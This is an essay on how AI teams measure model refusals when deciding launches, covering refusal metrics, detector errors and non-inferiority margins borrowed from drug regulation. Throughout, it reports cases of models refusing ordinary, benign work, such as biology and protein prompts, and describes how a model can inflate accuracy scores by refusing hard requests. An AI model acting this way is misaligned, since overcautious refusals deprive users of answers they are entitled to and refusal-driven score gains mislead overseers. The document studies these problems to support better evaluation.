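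LatchBio, a biology software company, had the same trouble with Fable 5.1, which answered only seven of 100 tasks on a benchmark called TxBench-PP. LatchBio found it difficult to compare Fable 5.1 with the earlier Claude Opus 5, because the samples had shrunk and the problems each model attempted differed in difficulty. Instead, it described individual cases in which Fable 5.1 reasoned better. Which tasks the model answered also depended partly on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another.

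A partial remedy is to compare two models only on requests that both attempted. Tessl, which sells tools for AI agents, did this on 917 tasks, where Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. It excluded 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished and Fable 5 refused. If those 26 count as zero for Fable 5, its average falls to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 has the higher average if it scored more than about 32 points on them on average. Using only shared tasks compares the models' skill fairly, but a customer who needed all 943 tasks done would probably have been better off with Opus 4.8.

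### A better score with no better answers

Counting refusals as failures, in turn, mixes skill with willingness. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict how a software environment would respond to an action, and scored refusals as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 21.63%, about three times Fable 5's 7.29%, mainly because it refused fewer tasks (41% against 80%). With refusals excluded, Fable 5.1 scored 36.62% and Fable 5 scored 36.84%.

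The sets of answered tasks were different, so equal scores don't prove equal skill, but most of the gain seems to have come from refusing less. This is a real improvement for somebody who wants the predictions, but it is misleading for somebody who wants to know whether the new training made the model more capable, because a score that counts refusals as failures can't by itself separate fewer refusals from greater skill.

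The table lists these results together. Some percentages are calculated from the published counts, and a dash means no fallback score is available.

| Test and model | Refused | Left out | As failures | With fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 74% | 42% | 11% | 23% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 9% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 38–44% | 89–100% | 56% | 93% |
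| MedQA, Fable 5 | 17% | 97% | 80% | – |
| GlobeBench, Fable 5 | 80% | 37% | 7% | – |
| GlobeBench, Fable 5.1 | 41% | 37% | 22% | – |

### Refusals that fall on one group

The cases so far involve a single average, but many measurements compare two groups of requests, and a model may refuse one group much more often than the other.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested whether language models can screen protein sequences for danger, using 100 harmless stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 82 of the benign sequences but on only 29 of the toxin stand-ins. It flagged 11 of those 29, a detection rate of 38% with refusals left out. Ali and colleagues warn that such a rate does not measure screening performance, because it is calculated from a skewed subset.

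Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the laboratory's software does when the model declines to answer. If the software lets the sequence through, Opus 4.8 caught 11 of 100 stand-ins. If the software stops the sequence, Opus 4.8 caught 82 of 100, but it also stopped 18 of the 100 benign sequences. Excluding refusals gives a detection rate of 38%.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found a case in which counting refusals made the results worse. They asked three small open models about people with mental health conditions, some American and some North Korean, in situations such as renting a room. One of the models, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. The other two refused none. Tests for bias commonly discard refusals before scoring, which here hid this difference completely.

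Kashif and colleagues then gave the refusals to seven scoring tools, including word lists and language models used as judges. A polite refusal contains no prejudiced words, so most of the tools that could tell responses apart scored it as unbiased. One judge had flagged responses about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as those about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 3.78, so North Koreans, the group Llama refused more often, appeared to face less bias than before. One word list did show a rise, but only because it contains the word "can", which matched "I can't".

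The study does not show how common the problem is, because the models were small and may have refused questions about North Korea because of sanctions rather than prejudice. But Kashif and colleagues recommend a remedy that applies generally, which is to report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers. No rule for scoring individual responses would have revealed the difference between groups, because each refusal looks harmless by itself.

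### Against always counting refusals as failures

A model can raise its total success by guessing, as the birthday example showed. If it guesses on a share m of requests that it would otherwise refuse, and each guess is right with probability g, total success rises by gm and the share of wrong answers rises by (1 − g)m.

GPQA Diamond offers four options per question. If Fable 5 had picked one at random each time it refused, its score with refusals counted as failures would have risen from 56% to roughly 65%, and its share of wrong answers would have risen by about 30 points. The guesses would not have served scientists any better. A team that selects candidates by total success will tend to keep models that guess instead of refusing.

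In one experiment, telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain halved its total success, but the published figures imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 51% of all questions to about 6%. A team that counts refusals as failures would reject this change, though many teams would accept it for a tool that gives people facts they can't check.

The other objection is that some refusals are correct. Fable 5.1 almost always refused LatchBio's tasks on how viruses escape immunity and how pathogens adapt to new hosts, which is roughly what a biosecurity safeguard is meant to do. It also refused to interpret ordinary human genome data, where the danger is much less clear. Scoring both kinds of refusal as zero treats a working safeguard the same as a faulty one, and the surest way to raise the score is to remove the safeguard. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that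 Fable's classifiers block the tasks in a coding test called ProgramBench, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the extra safeguards, scores between 84% and 93%. Counting refusals as failures would give Fable 5 a zero on ProgramBench whether or not the tasks were dangerous.

Declining can be the right answer for more ordinary reasons. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, lists abstention among the five abilities that the LongMemEval benchmark tests. Some measurements have no right answers. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which surveys what AI models prefer, records refusals as a separate outcome because treating them as zeros or missing data would misrepresent them.

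A team can reduce both problems by marking in advance which requests the model should refuse, and by subtracting points for wrong answers, as the Omniscience Index does. To do this, the team must judge which requests are dangerous and how bad an error is, and people will disagree about both.

### What a repaired metric replaces

If refusals count as failures, a model can no longer appear more skilled just by refusing more often. A team worried only about that problem could score refusals this way and would not need a guardrail for it.

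The repaired metric does not limit how many people the model turns away. The candidate that the launch rule rejected for raising refusals from 5% to 9% has a total success of 80.1%, compared with 76% for the baseline, so it could launch under the repaired metric. It would even rank above the candidate that the rule accepted, which has a total success of 78%. That ranking is defensible because more people get a right answer. But the refusal rate has nearly doubled, and the people who lose their answers may all work in the same field, as the biologists using Fable 5 did. A guardrail is for teams that want to limit such losses regardless of gains elsewhere.

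Scoring the fallback's answers protects even less against refusals. If the baseline serves as the fallback, a candidate that refused every request would score the same as the baseline, and its refusals would show up only in the cost, the delay and the fallback rate. So a team that scores the whole product needs a guardrail on how often the candidate refuses, measured before any other model answers. A team that switches to total success also needs a second guardrail, on the share of wrong answers, because guessing becomes the easy way to raise its primary metric.

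## Choosing and measuring the refusal guardrail

The refusal rate is one of several metrics that could serve as a guardrail for a launch judged on success given attempt. A team could also track the attempt rate in each slice (a subset of requests it defines in advance, for example by subject or difficulty), total success on a fixed set of requests, how often the product hands a conversation to a human, or how often users ask the same thing again.

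### Four tests for a guardrail

A guardrail metric should move when the feared harm occurs, and the team should be able to measure it precisely before launch. It should have a clear bad direction, or people will argue about whether a change in it is bad. It should not improve through a shortcut that also improves the primary metric. The share of attempted answers that contain an error fails this last test, because refusing hard requests improves it too.

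| Possible guardrail | Moves with the harm | Clear bad direction | Precise before launch | Resists the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Yes | On suitable requests | Yes | Yes |
| Attempt rate per slice | Yes | On suitable requests | Less so in small slices | Yes |
| Total success on a fixed set | Not always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escalation to a human | Not always | No | Only in a live trial | No |
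| Users asking again | Not always | No | Only in a live trial | No |

Refusing more requests can't help a model pass a guardrail on its refusal rate, because each extra refusal raises the rate. The metric's weakness is that some extra refusals are correct, but the team can largely deal with this by choosing which requests to count.

The attempt rate in a slice is one minus the refusal rate there, so attempt rates by slice show the overall refusal rate in more detail. Suppose 2% of requests are about biology and a candidate refuses all of them. The overall refusal rate rises by at most two points, which is within the example margin, but the attempt rate for biology falls to zero. Slice rates are less precise because they use fewer requests. At a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.2 points on 10,000 requests but 1.5 points on a slice of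 200.

A guardrail on total success would have passed the candidate that raised refusals from 5% to 9%, because gains elsewhere can offset the answers that users lose to refusals.

The rate of escalation to a human may rise because the product fails more often or because it has become better at spotting cases that need a person. A candidate can also lower the rate by refusing outright where the baseline would have called in a human. The rate at which users repeat a refused request is similarly ambiguous, because users who give up don't ask again. Bing found the same ambiguity in queries per session. Escalation and repeat-request rates are probably more useful for monitoring a product after launch, when they may reveal problems that the stored requests missed.

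### What counts as a refusal

A model sometimes announces a refusal and gives the answer anyway, or promises an answer and gives none. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted replies by what they delivered. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. A reply that delivered the whole task counted as full compliance, one that delivered a recognisable part counted as partial compliance, and anything else counted as non-compliance. Two people who independently sorted 100 replies agreed on every one.

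Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, apply the same principle to hard cases. They count a vague reply with no content as a refusal, because the user has nothing to act on, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. They label a reply that only asks for missing details as ambiguous, and include it in the total without counting it as a refusal.

In a launch rule, that last ruling could let a candidate raise its score by answering hard requests with needless questions. If the primary metric leaves out clarifying questions and the guardrail doesn't count them, the candidate can do this without raising its measured refusal rate. The team should therefore classify every reply as either an attempt, which it grades, or a refusal, which counts toward the guardrail.

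Evaluators also need to decide how to count blocks by a separate filter. Li and colleagues excluded them, and they made up only 2% of cases. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) counted them as direct refusals in *RefusalBench*, a test of how models handle biological research prompts. In a side test of 15 prompts that any model should refuse, all 300 results from Anthropic's four models were filter blocks. Excluding blocks would have left no replies from these models to score.

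For the example rule, the following definitions would work:

| Reply | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Refusal | The user gets no answer |
| Partial answer | Attempt | The team can grade what is there, and marks it wrong if the substance is missing |
| Safe alternative | Refusal | The reply may be useful, but it doesn't do what the user asked |
| Clarifying question | Refusal, if the request was clear enough to answer | Otherwise the request doesn't belong in the set |
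| Block by a separate filter | Refusal | The user can't tell which part of the system declined |
| Fallback | Refusal by the candidate | The other model's answer says nothing about the candidate |
| "I don't know" | Refusal | The primary metric leaves it out |

Some of these choices are debatable. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals offered a substantive alternative, such as safer information on the same topic, which a user may well prefer to a bare refusal. A team that wants to reward these replies can record them separately, as long as it doesn't drop them from both metrics. Counting partial answers as attempts also relies on strict grading, since soft refusals are one way to avoid the rule.

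### 30% or 47%

*RefusalBench* shows how much depends on the definition. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set pose the same task for different targets: a harmless human protein (benign), a protein from a serious pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use, meaning the research could serve medicine or weapons). They sent each of the 141 prompts to each of 19 models five times.

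Three AI models acted as judges, none of them from a company whose model it was judging. They sorted each reply into one of five classes:

- full compliance
- partial compliance, which leaves out substantial parts of the task
- indirect refusal, which deflects or answers a narrower question
- direct refusal
- non-responsive, which means off topic, cut off or empty

Each reply received the label that at least two of the three judges chose. If all three disagreed, it received the most restrictive of their labels. This happened for 2% of replies, and in almost every case the judges differed only over the kind of refusal.

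Under the strict definition, which counts direct and indirect refusals, the models refused 30.2% of the time. A looser definition that also counts partial answers (15.8%) and non-responsive replies (1.3%) raises the rate to 47.3%. For benign prompts alone, the strict rate was 20.0% and the looser rate was 38.0%. These gaps are many times larger than a two-point margin, so a team has to measure the baseline and the candidate by the same definition.

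Counting partial answers as refusals hardly changed the order of the models. The rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. But the choice can change which of two models ranks as more restrictive. On the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the time and gave partial answers 64% of the time, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% and gave partial answers 21%. Gemini was therefore less restrictive by the strict definition, but more restrictive if partial answers count as refusals.

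The order changed far more when Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. The result, a measure known as Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses all the dual-use prompts and no benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, at 94.6% of all prompts, but its J was only 0.04 because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J, at 0.79. It refused 82% of the dual-use prompts and 3% of the benign ones. (A high J isn't proof of good judgement, since even the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research.)

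### Which requests to count

The choice of requests matters just as much when a team compares two versions of one model. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the refusal rate on all the *RefusalBench* prompts rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. It stayed at 100% on dual-use prompts but rose from 33.3% to 76.6% on benign ones. A team that tested only dual-use prompts would have missed the change, and a team that pooled all the prompts would have seen a rise of 16 percentage points instead of the 43-point rise on benign prompts.

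A team that counts refusals over all live traffic can't tell whether a rise means the candidate model has become more careful or less useful. Live traffic represents users best, but it includes dangerous requests and unanswerable questions that nobody has labeled.

A refusal guardrail could instead use harmless requests that look risky. Weidener and colleagues describe two such sets: XSTest, with 250 hand-written prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. Refusing any of these requests is a mistake, and cautious models do it often enough to measure. However, such requests are probably a small part of ordinary use, so a two-point rise in their refusal rate may affect few users. The sets are also designed to detect misplaced caution about harm, so they could miss a candidate model that refuses requests because they are hard.

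The remaining option is a set of questions known to be answerable. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) show why it helps to separate these from unanswerable ones. They trained a small model to say "I don't know" when a question can't be resolved, such as a maths problem that never defines one of its variables. The table compares this model with the model they started from and with a version trained without a penalty for declining answerable questions.

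| | Original | Trained | Trained without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 68.1% | 82.4% |
| Declined, answerable questions | 18.8% | 20.4% | 36.2% |
| Total success, answerable questions | 48.8% | 57.2% | 46.1% |

On answerable questions, the trained model's refusal rate was only 1.6 points above the original's, and its success given attempt rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so it would pass the example rule. On an even mix of both kinds of question, its refusal rate would rise by 30 points and the rule would block it, although nearly all the added refusals were right. Removing the penalty would add another 15 points on the same mix, and about half of those added refusals would be wrong. These two changes are easy to tell apart by the refusal rate on answerable questions, but not by the pooled rate.

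Testing only whether a model refuses when it should is no better. In an unrelated benchmark also called *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions that models could answer from a supplied document. Some changes were slight, while others left the question without a reliable answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused over 60% of those it should have answered.

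Muhamed and colleagues began with questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly, so that any later failure had to come from the alteration. A launch team shouldn't copy this step, because a set containing only questions the baseline gets right is too easy, and a candidate that refuses hard requests may refuse very few of the questions in it. "Answerable" should mean that a right answer exists and the system has no good reason to withhold it, whether or not the baseline finds it.

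So the example rule should measure refusals on requests that the system ought to answer, in roughly the mix that users send, including the hard ones. Any rise in refusals on this set is bad, whereas a rise across all requests could be good or bad. The team can track refusals of dangerous requests on a separate set, where a fall would be bad.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, found that refusal rates varied widely between companies and concluded that there is no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. It labels each task by biosafety level and type of risk so that developers can decide for themselves which tasks a model should refuse.

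### How a detector's errors hide a breach

Teams with thousands of replies usually use software to find the refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing AI applications, lists three common methods: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained to detect refusals, and asking a general AI model to judge. All three misclassify some replies, which usually makes a rise in refusals look smaller than it is.

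In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) checked a phrase search for refusals on 160 replies, half of which an independent judge classed as refusals. The search found 46 of the 80 refusals (57.5%) and wrongly flagged one of the 80 other replies (1.25%). It mostly missed replies that declined without a stock phrase, for example by saying that the request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype".

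To see what this does to a guardrail, let R be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector finds, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The detector flags sR correctly and f(1 − R) by mistake, so the observed rate is

p = sR + f(1 − R) = f + (s − f)R

If s and f are the same for the baseline and the candidate, subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the first f and leaves

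observed rise = (s − f) × true rise

Using the same detector on both models therefore doesn't cancel its errors. With the figures from Khan and colleagues, s − f is 0.5625, so a true rise of two points appears as about 1.1 points. If the baseline refuses 5% of requests and the candidate 8.5%, the detector reports 4.1% and 6.0%, a rise of just under two points. The candidate passes, although its true rise of 3.5 points is well over the margin.

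The replies in this check came from small models that the researchers had artificially pushed towards refusing, and some were gibberish, so the error rates might not apply elsewhere. But *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a phrase search and a judge model trained to recognise refusals, and found similar error rates using human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The table gives the error rates from both studies, some calculated from the published figures, and shows how they would change a refusal rate.

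| Detector | Refusals found | Others wrongly flagged | A true rate of 5% appears as | A true rise of 2 points appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search, Khan and colleagues | 57.5% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 1.1 points |
| Phrase search, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 56.4% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 1.1 points |
| Trained judge, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 92.6% | 12.3% | 16.3% | 1.6 points |

The trained judge gives the best estimate of how much the refusal rate rises between two models, even though its estimate of the rate itself is the worst. A guardrail that compares two models depends on the rise, but the judge's many false flags also add random error.

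Phrase searches do better when models refuse in standard wording. In *RefusalBench*, a phrase search agreed with the three judges on 97.3% of a sample of 150. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 90.0% agreement with human labels for a phrase search and 96.3% for a trained classifier. Both figures cover only replies on which the human labellers agreed. The excluded replies included partial answers, which are the hardest for any detector to classify.

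Other detectors err mainly by labelling answers as refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people reviewed 500 replies that a small AI judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer, often buried in caveats. With a detector like this, a candidate that only hedges more could appear to refuse more, and the guardrail might wrongly block it.

### Calibrating the detector and freezing it

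If a team knows s and f, it can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one:

R = (p − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. To correct an observed rise, the team divides it by s − f. To estimate s and f, people label a sample of replies as refusals or not, and the team compares their labels with the detector's.

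The labellers should not see the detector's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented recommendations, reports that its labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict and so drew labellers towards it. Labellers also need written rules for borderline replies, because even careful people disagree about them.

The labelled sample has to contain enough refusals. If 5% of replies are refusals, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten. Even the 80 refusals in the check by Khan and colleagues give s a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. If the detector reports a rise of 1.5 points, the corrected estimate is 2.7 points, but the uncertainty in s alone allows anything from about 2.2 to 3.3. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In the recommendation study, one dataset had only three labelled examples of one class, and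 three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, because it divides by that difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample, and a way to choose the sample so that the interval is narrower.

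People should label replies from both models, because a change in training can alter how a model refuses as well as how often. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0% to 4%. A detector that looks for "I'm sorry" would find far fewer refusals in the newer models. Suppose a detector finds 57.5% of the baseline's refusals but only 30% of the candidate's, because the candidate words them differently. If true refusals rise from 5% to 8.5%, the observed rate falls from 4.1% to 3.7%. The guardrail would then show an improvement even though the candidate breaks the margin, and a correction based only on the baseline's replies would not reveal the error.

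The team should freeze the detector before seeing any of the candidate's results. This includes the phrase list or the exact version of the judge model, the judge's instructions, the rule for ties, and the treatment of blocks and errors. Li and colleagues' AI judge, for example, refused to classify 0.5% of the replies. The team should then run the frozen detector on both models' replies, since an old figure for the baseline may come from a different detector. The system prompt must stay fixed too, unless the team is changing it. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts, one of which told models to refuse when in doubt, the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 points.

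The same experiment shows how the definition of a refusal can change after the results are in. Some of the usual judges were unavailable, so Weidener and colleagues used replacements. One replacement classified 58% of the replies it reviewed as non-responsive, although many of those were long technical answers. The researchers then stopped counting non-responsive replies as refusals in that experiment. They disclosed the change and published figures under both definitions, and their main findings held under each. In a launch, the people making such a change would know which result they wanted, and the change could easily move the refusal rate by more than two points.

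Even with the detector frozen, the team can estimate s and f afresh for each candidate instead of reusing old values. It can decide in advance how many replies people will label from each model and how it will apply the correction. If the labels show that the detector has failed, the team should repair it and rerun both models on new requests.

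## Setting the allowed margin before launch

A team can measure the refusal rates of the baseline and the candidate with a fixed set of requests and a frozen detector, but it still has to decide how far the candidate's rate may exceed the baseline's. In the example rule, the limit is two percentage points. Ignoring random error, a team that adopts this rule agrees to launch a candidate whose refusal rate is 1.9 points higher than the baseline's if the primary metric improves, and to reject one whose rate is 2.1 points higher, however good its answers are.

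### Absolute margins, relative margins and ceilings

A two-point margin is absolute, so it stays the same whatever the baseline's refusal rate. If the baseline refuses 1% of requests, the candidate may refuse 3%, which triples refusals. If the baseline refuses 20%, the candidate may refuse 22%, which increases refusals by only a tenth. A relative margin grows with the baseline's rate, while a fixed ceiling does not depend on it. The table gives the highest refusal rate that each kind of limit permits.

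| Baseline refuses | Two-point margin | 40% relative margin | Ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| 20% | 22% | 28% | 10% |

An absolute margin probably suits most products, because one more refusal does about the same harm to the person who gets it whether refusals are rare or common. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* recommends stating the margin in units that correspond to an effect on users, such as percentage points or milliseconds.

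An absolute margin that sounds small can be large relative to the rate of a rare event. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, collected the margins of 174 medical trials. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin was ten percentage points, and the established treatment succeeded 82% of the time on average. If success falls from 82% to 72%, failures rise from 18% to 28%, an increase of more than half. For the same reason, a team whose baseline model refuses only 1% of requests may want a margin well under two percentage points.

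Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, set a ceiling on the share of harmless prompts a model could refuse. They edited a small part of a model's parameters to make it refuse one category of harmful prompts, such as prompts about crime. For each edit, they looked for the strength that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts below 10%. They raised the cap to 15% for health and legal prompts, where the line between harmful and harmless is less clear. The unedited models refused between 0.4% and 1.4% of harmless prompts, so the 10% cap allowed at least a sevenfold increase. Some of the final models still exceeded it. For example, Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.6% of harmless prompts before it was edited to refuse sexual content and 12.8% afterward.

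A ceiling like this is reasonable in research that compares methods, but it works poorly for launches. It permits a very large deterioration in one step when the baseline is low, and it blocks improvements when the baseline is high. For example, a candidate that cuts refusals from 20% to 15% would still fail.

Whatever form the limit takes, the team should work out how it would affect users. At the full two-point margin, a product that receives 10 million suitable requests a day would refuse 200,000 more of them. If the baseline would have answered 40% of those correctly, users lose 80,000 correct answers a day. For a user who sends ten requests a day, a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 7% raises the chance of at least one refusal that day from 40% to 52%, if refusals are spread randomly across requests. They usually aren't, so some users would notice nothing and others would notice a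 lot. A manager who readily agrees to "two points" may hesitate at 200,000 refusals, and it is better to discover this before the test.

### Four ways to find the number

The most direct way to set a margin is to ask what is the smallest rise in the metric that users or the business would mind. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) advises drug companies to consult patients and look at earlier trials, including those where experts judged a difference too small to matter. An AI team can look at its past launches. If complaints went up after a launch that raised refusals by three points, but not after one that raised them by one and a half, the margin should be nearer to one and a half. The agency also expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest difference patients would consider important, since any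 difference within the margin should be tolerable.

*Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, by Nettiksimmons, a data scientist at the clothing company Stitch Fix, describes a useful check from an older European guideline. The team imagines results that leave no doubt that the new version is worse and that the difference is smaller than the margin. If the team would not accept that outcome, the margin is too wide. For the example rule, the team should ask whether it would launch knowing that the rise is between 1 and 1.9 points.

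A second method starts from the variation between two measurements of the same model. Suppose the baseline refuses 5% of requests, and the team measures it twice on fresh samples of 1,000. The second result will exceed the first by more than half a percentage point about 30% of the time, and by more than two points about 2% of the time. With samples of 10,000, it will exceed the first by more than half a point only about 5% of the time. The variation is even smaller if both runs use the same requests, because the model responds to most of them the same way both times.

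This gives a minimum for the margin, because a limit within the normal variation would block a model even when it is compared with itself. It doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin merely because a trial of practical size can meet it. A team that can't distinguish a tolerable rise from noise needs to test more requests rather than widen the margin.

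The team can also work out how many extra refusals it would accept for a given gain. If the baseline model refuses 5% of requests and gets 80% of its attempts right, its total success is 76%. The team hopes the new model will get 83% of its attempts right. If refusals stay at 5%, total success will rise to 78.9%, but each extra point of refusals lowers it by 0.83 points. With two extra points, total success is 77.2%, and users keep about 40% of the gain. With 3.4 extra points, they keep none. A team that wants users to keep at least half of the gain would set the margin at 1.7 points.

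If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the break-even point rises from 3.4 points to 5.7, because a refusal is now better than an error. Two teams with the same models could therefore reasonably choose different margins if one team's product gives medical facts and the other's suggests recipes.

The last method uses the ceiling on how much added refusals can lift the score. Let g be the gain in success given attempt that the team hopes for, with a and r again standing for the baseline's success given attempt and its refusal rate. If the baseline would have got every newly refused request wrong, refusals alone produce a gain of g when the refusal rate rises by

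m = g(1 − r) / (a + g)

With g = 0.03, r = 0.05 and a = 0.8, m is 3.4 points, the same as the break-even point above. They match because a candidate whose entire apparent gain comes from turning wrong answers into refusals adds no right answers, so total success does not change.

With a margin below 3.4 points, refusals alone therefore can't produce a three-point win, unless the candidate also swaps some refusals for others. With a two-point margin, refusals can contribute at most 1.7 of the three points. But if the team usually gains one point at a time, the same formula gives a limit of 1.2 points, so a two-point margin would let a candidate win through refusals alone. The team should then tighten the margin or require a larger gain.

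These methods narrow the margin to a range rather than a single number. In the example, with samples of 10,000 requests, the variation between two runs rules out margins much below half a point, and the bound rules out margins above 3.4 points. The team has to choose a margin within that range by judging how much harm is acceptable.

### How drug regulators set a margin

Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. When an effective treatment exists for a serious illness, it is usually unethical to give some patients a placebo. Researchers instead try to show that the new drug is not worse than the established one by more than an allowed margin.

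The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) derives the margin in two steps, described in its *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The first step uses past trials to estimate M1, the whole effect of the established drug over a placebo. If a new drug could be worse than the old one by more than M1, it might have no effect at all. The second step uses medical judgement to set M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, which can never be larger than M1.

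The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials together showed that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points, and this cautious figure became M1. The FDA held that a new drug of this kind should keep at least half of the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial called INJECT then ruled out an increase in the death rate as large as 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

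For later drugs of this type, the FDA switched to a relative margin. Death rates after heart attacks had been falling even in the placebo groups, so streptokinase was probably saving fewer lives per hundred patients, and a margin based on the old 2.1 points would have been too wide. The trial of the next drug, tenecteplase, had to show that its death rate was less than 1.14 times that of its comparator. An AI team faces a similar problem if it sets an absolute margin when the baseline refuses 10% of requests and still uses it when the baseline refuses 1%.

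The FDA admits that the convention of keeping half the established drug's effect is partly for convenience, because a trial that had to show more would often need too many patients. The European Medicines Agency warns that choosing a fraction does not by itself justify a margin clinically. If the established drug has a very large effect, losing half of it may be far too much.

Nettiksimmons applies the first step to software. The margin for the next version should be smaller than the gain the current version made over its predecessor. Otherwise the next version could undo the whole gain and still pass. Suppose the current model cut refusals from 8% to 5%. M1 is then three points, and a team that wants to keep at least half of the improvement would let refusals rise by at most 1.5 points in the next model. Separating evidence from judgement is useful here too, because it shows how much of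 the margin people can check rather than only debate.

The analogy also fails in other ways. A launch has no placebo, so M1 exists only if an earlier change lowered refusals. If the last three launches all raised refusals, the method gives no upper limit. The regulators' margin also usually applies to the trial's main outcome, whereas refusals are closer to a side effect. The FDA's guidance expressly excludes using such trials to evaluate safety. The European draft does cover safety, and it describes the safety margin as an acceptable increase in risk, which is a better model for refusals.

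AI teams have one advantage over drug researchers, who can't measure M1 in the new trial and have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did years ago. An AI team that has kept an old model can run it again on today's requests.

### Why the margin has to come first

The argument for fixing the rule before anyone sees the results has four premises:

1. A team can reasonably choose among several margins, request sets, detectors and decision rules.
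2. Some candidates pass under one choice and fail under another.
3. People who have seen the results know which choices would let the candidate pass, and some of them want it to launch.
4. People find the arguments for a choice more convincing when it gives the result they want.

When people choose the rule after seeing the results, a pass is weak evidence about the candidate. People can skew the result this way without being dishonest. An engineer who looks closely at the request set only after a failure will probably find some faulty requests, and removing them will seem like good practice, even though nobody would have looked for them after a pass.

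Suppose the allowed margin is a two-point rise in refusals, a candidate's true rise is three points, and the team can choose from five combinations of request set and detector. Each combination has a 20% chance of showing a rise below two points. If the team commits to one combination before launch, the candidate has a 20% chance of passing. If the team can choose after seeing all five results, the chance that at least one is a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the results are independent. In practice the combinations would share many replies, so the chance would be lower than 67% but still well above 20%.

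Leaving even one of the four choices open can make fixing the others pointless. If a team fixes the margin but not the detector, it could choose a phrase search, which can measure a 3.5-point rise in refusals as just under two points. If it leaves the request set open, it can dilute a large rise in refusals of harmless requests by adding dangerous requests that both models refuse.

If the decision rule is left open, people can change the question after seeing the results. The European Medicines Agency describes sponsors who set out to show that a drug is better, fail, and then argue that it is at least no worse. The agency considers this rarely acceptable, partly because nobody chose a suitable margin in advance. The same can happen in a model launch when a candidate fails to improve the primary metric and somebody points out that it is cheaper to run. The lower cost may be a good reason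 to launch it, but the team should then test it as a cheaper replacement, with a margin on success as well as on refusals.

Regulators treat a result as weak evidence if researchers set the margin after seeing the data, even if they did so in good faith. The European draft strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence the choice. The FDA says that a finding of non-inferiority is not sufficient if researchers set the margin only after they knew the results.

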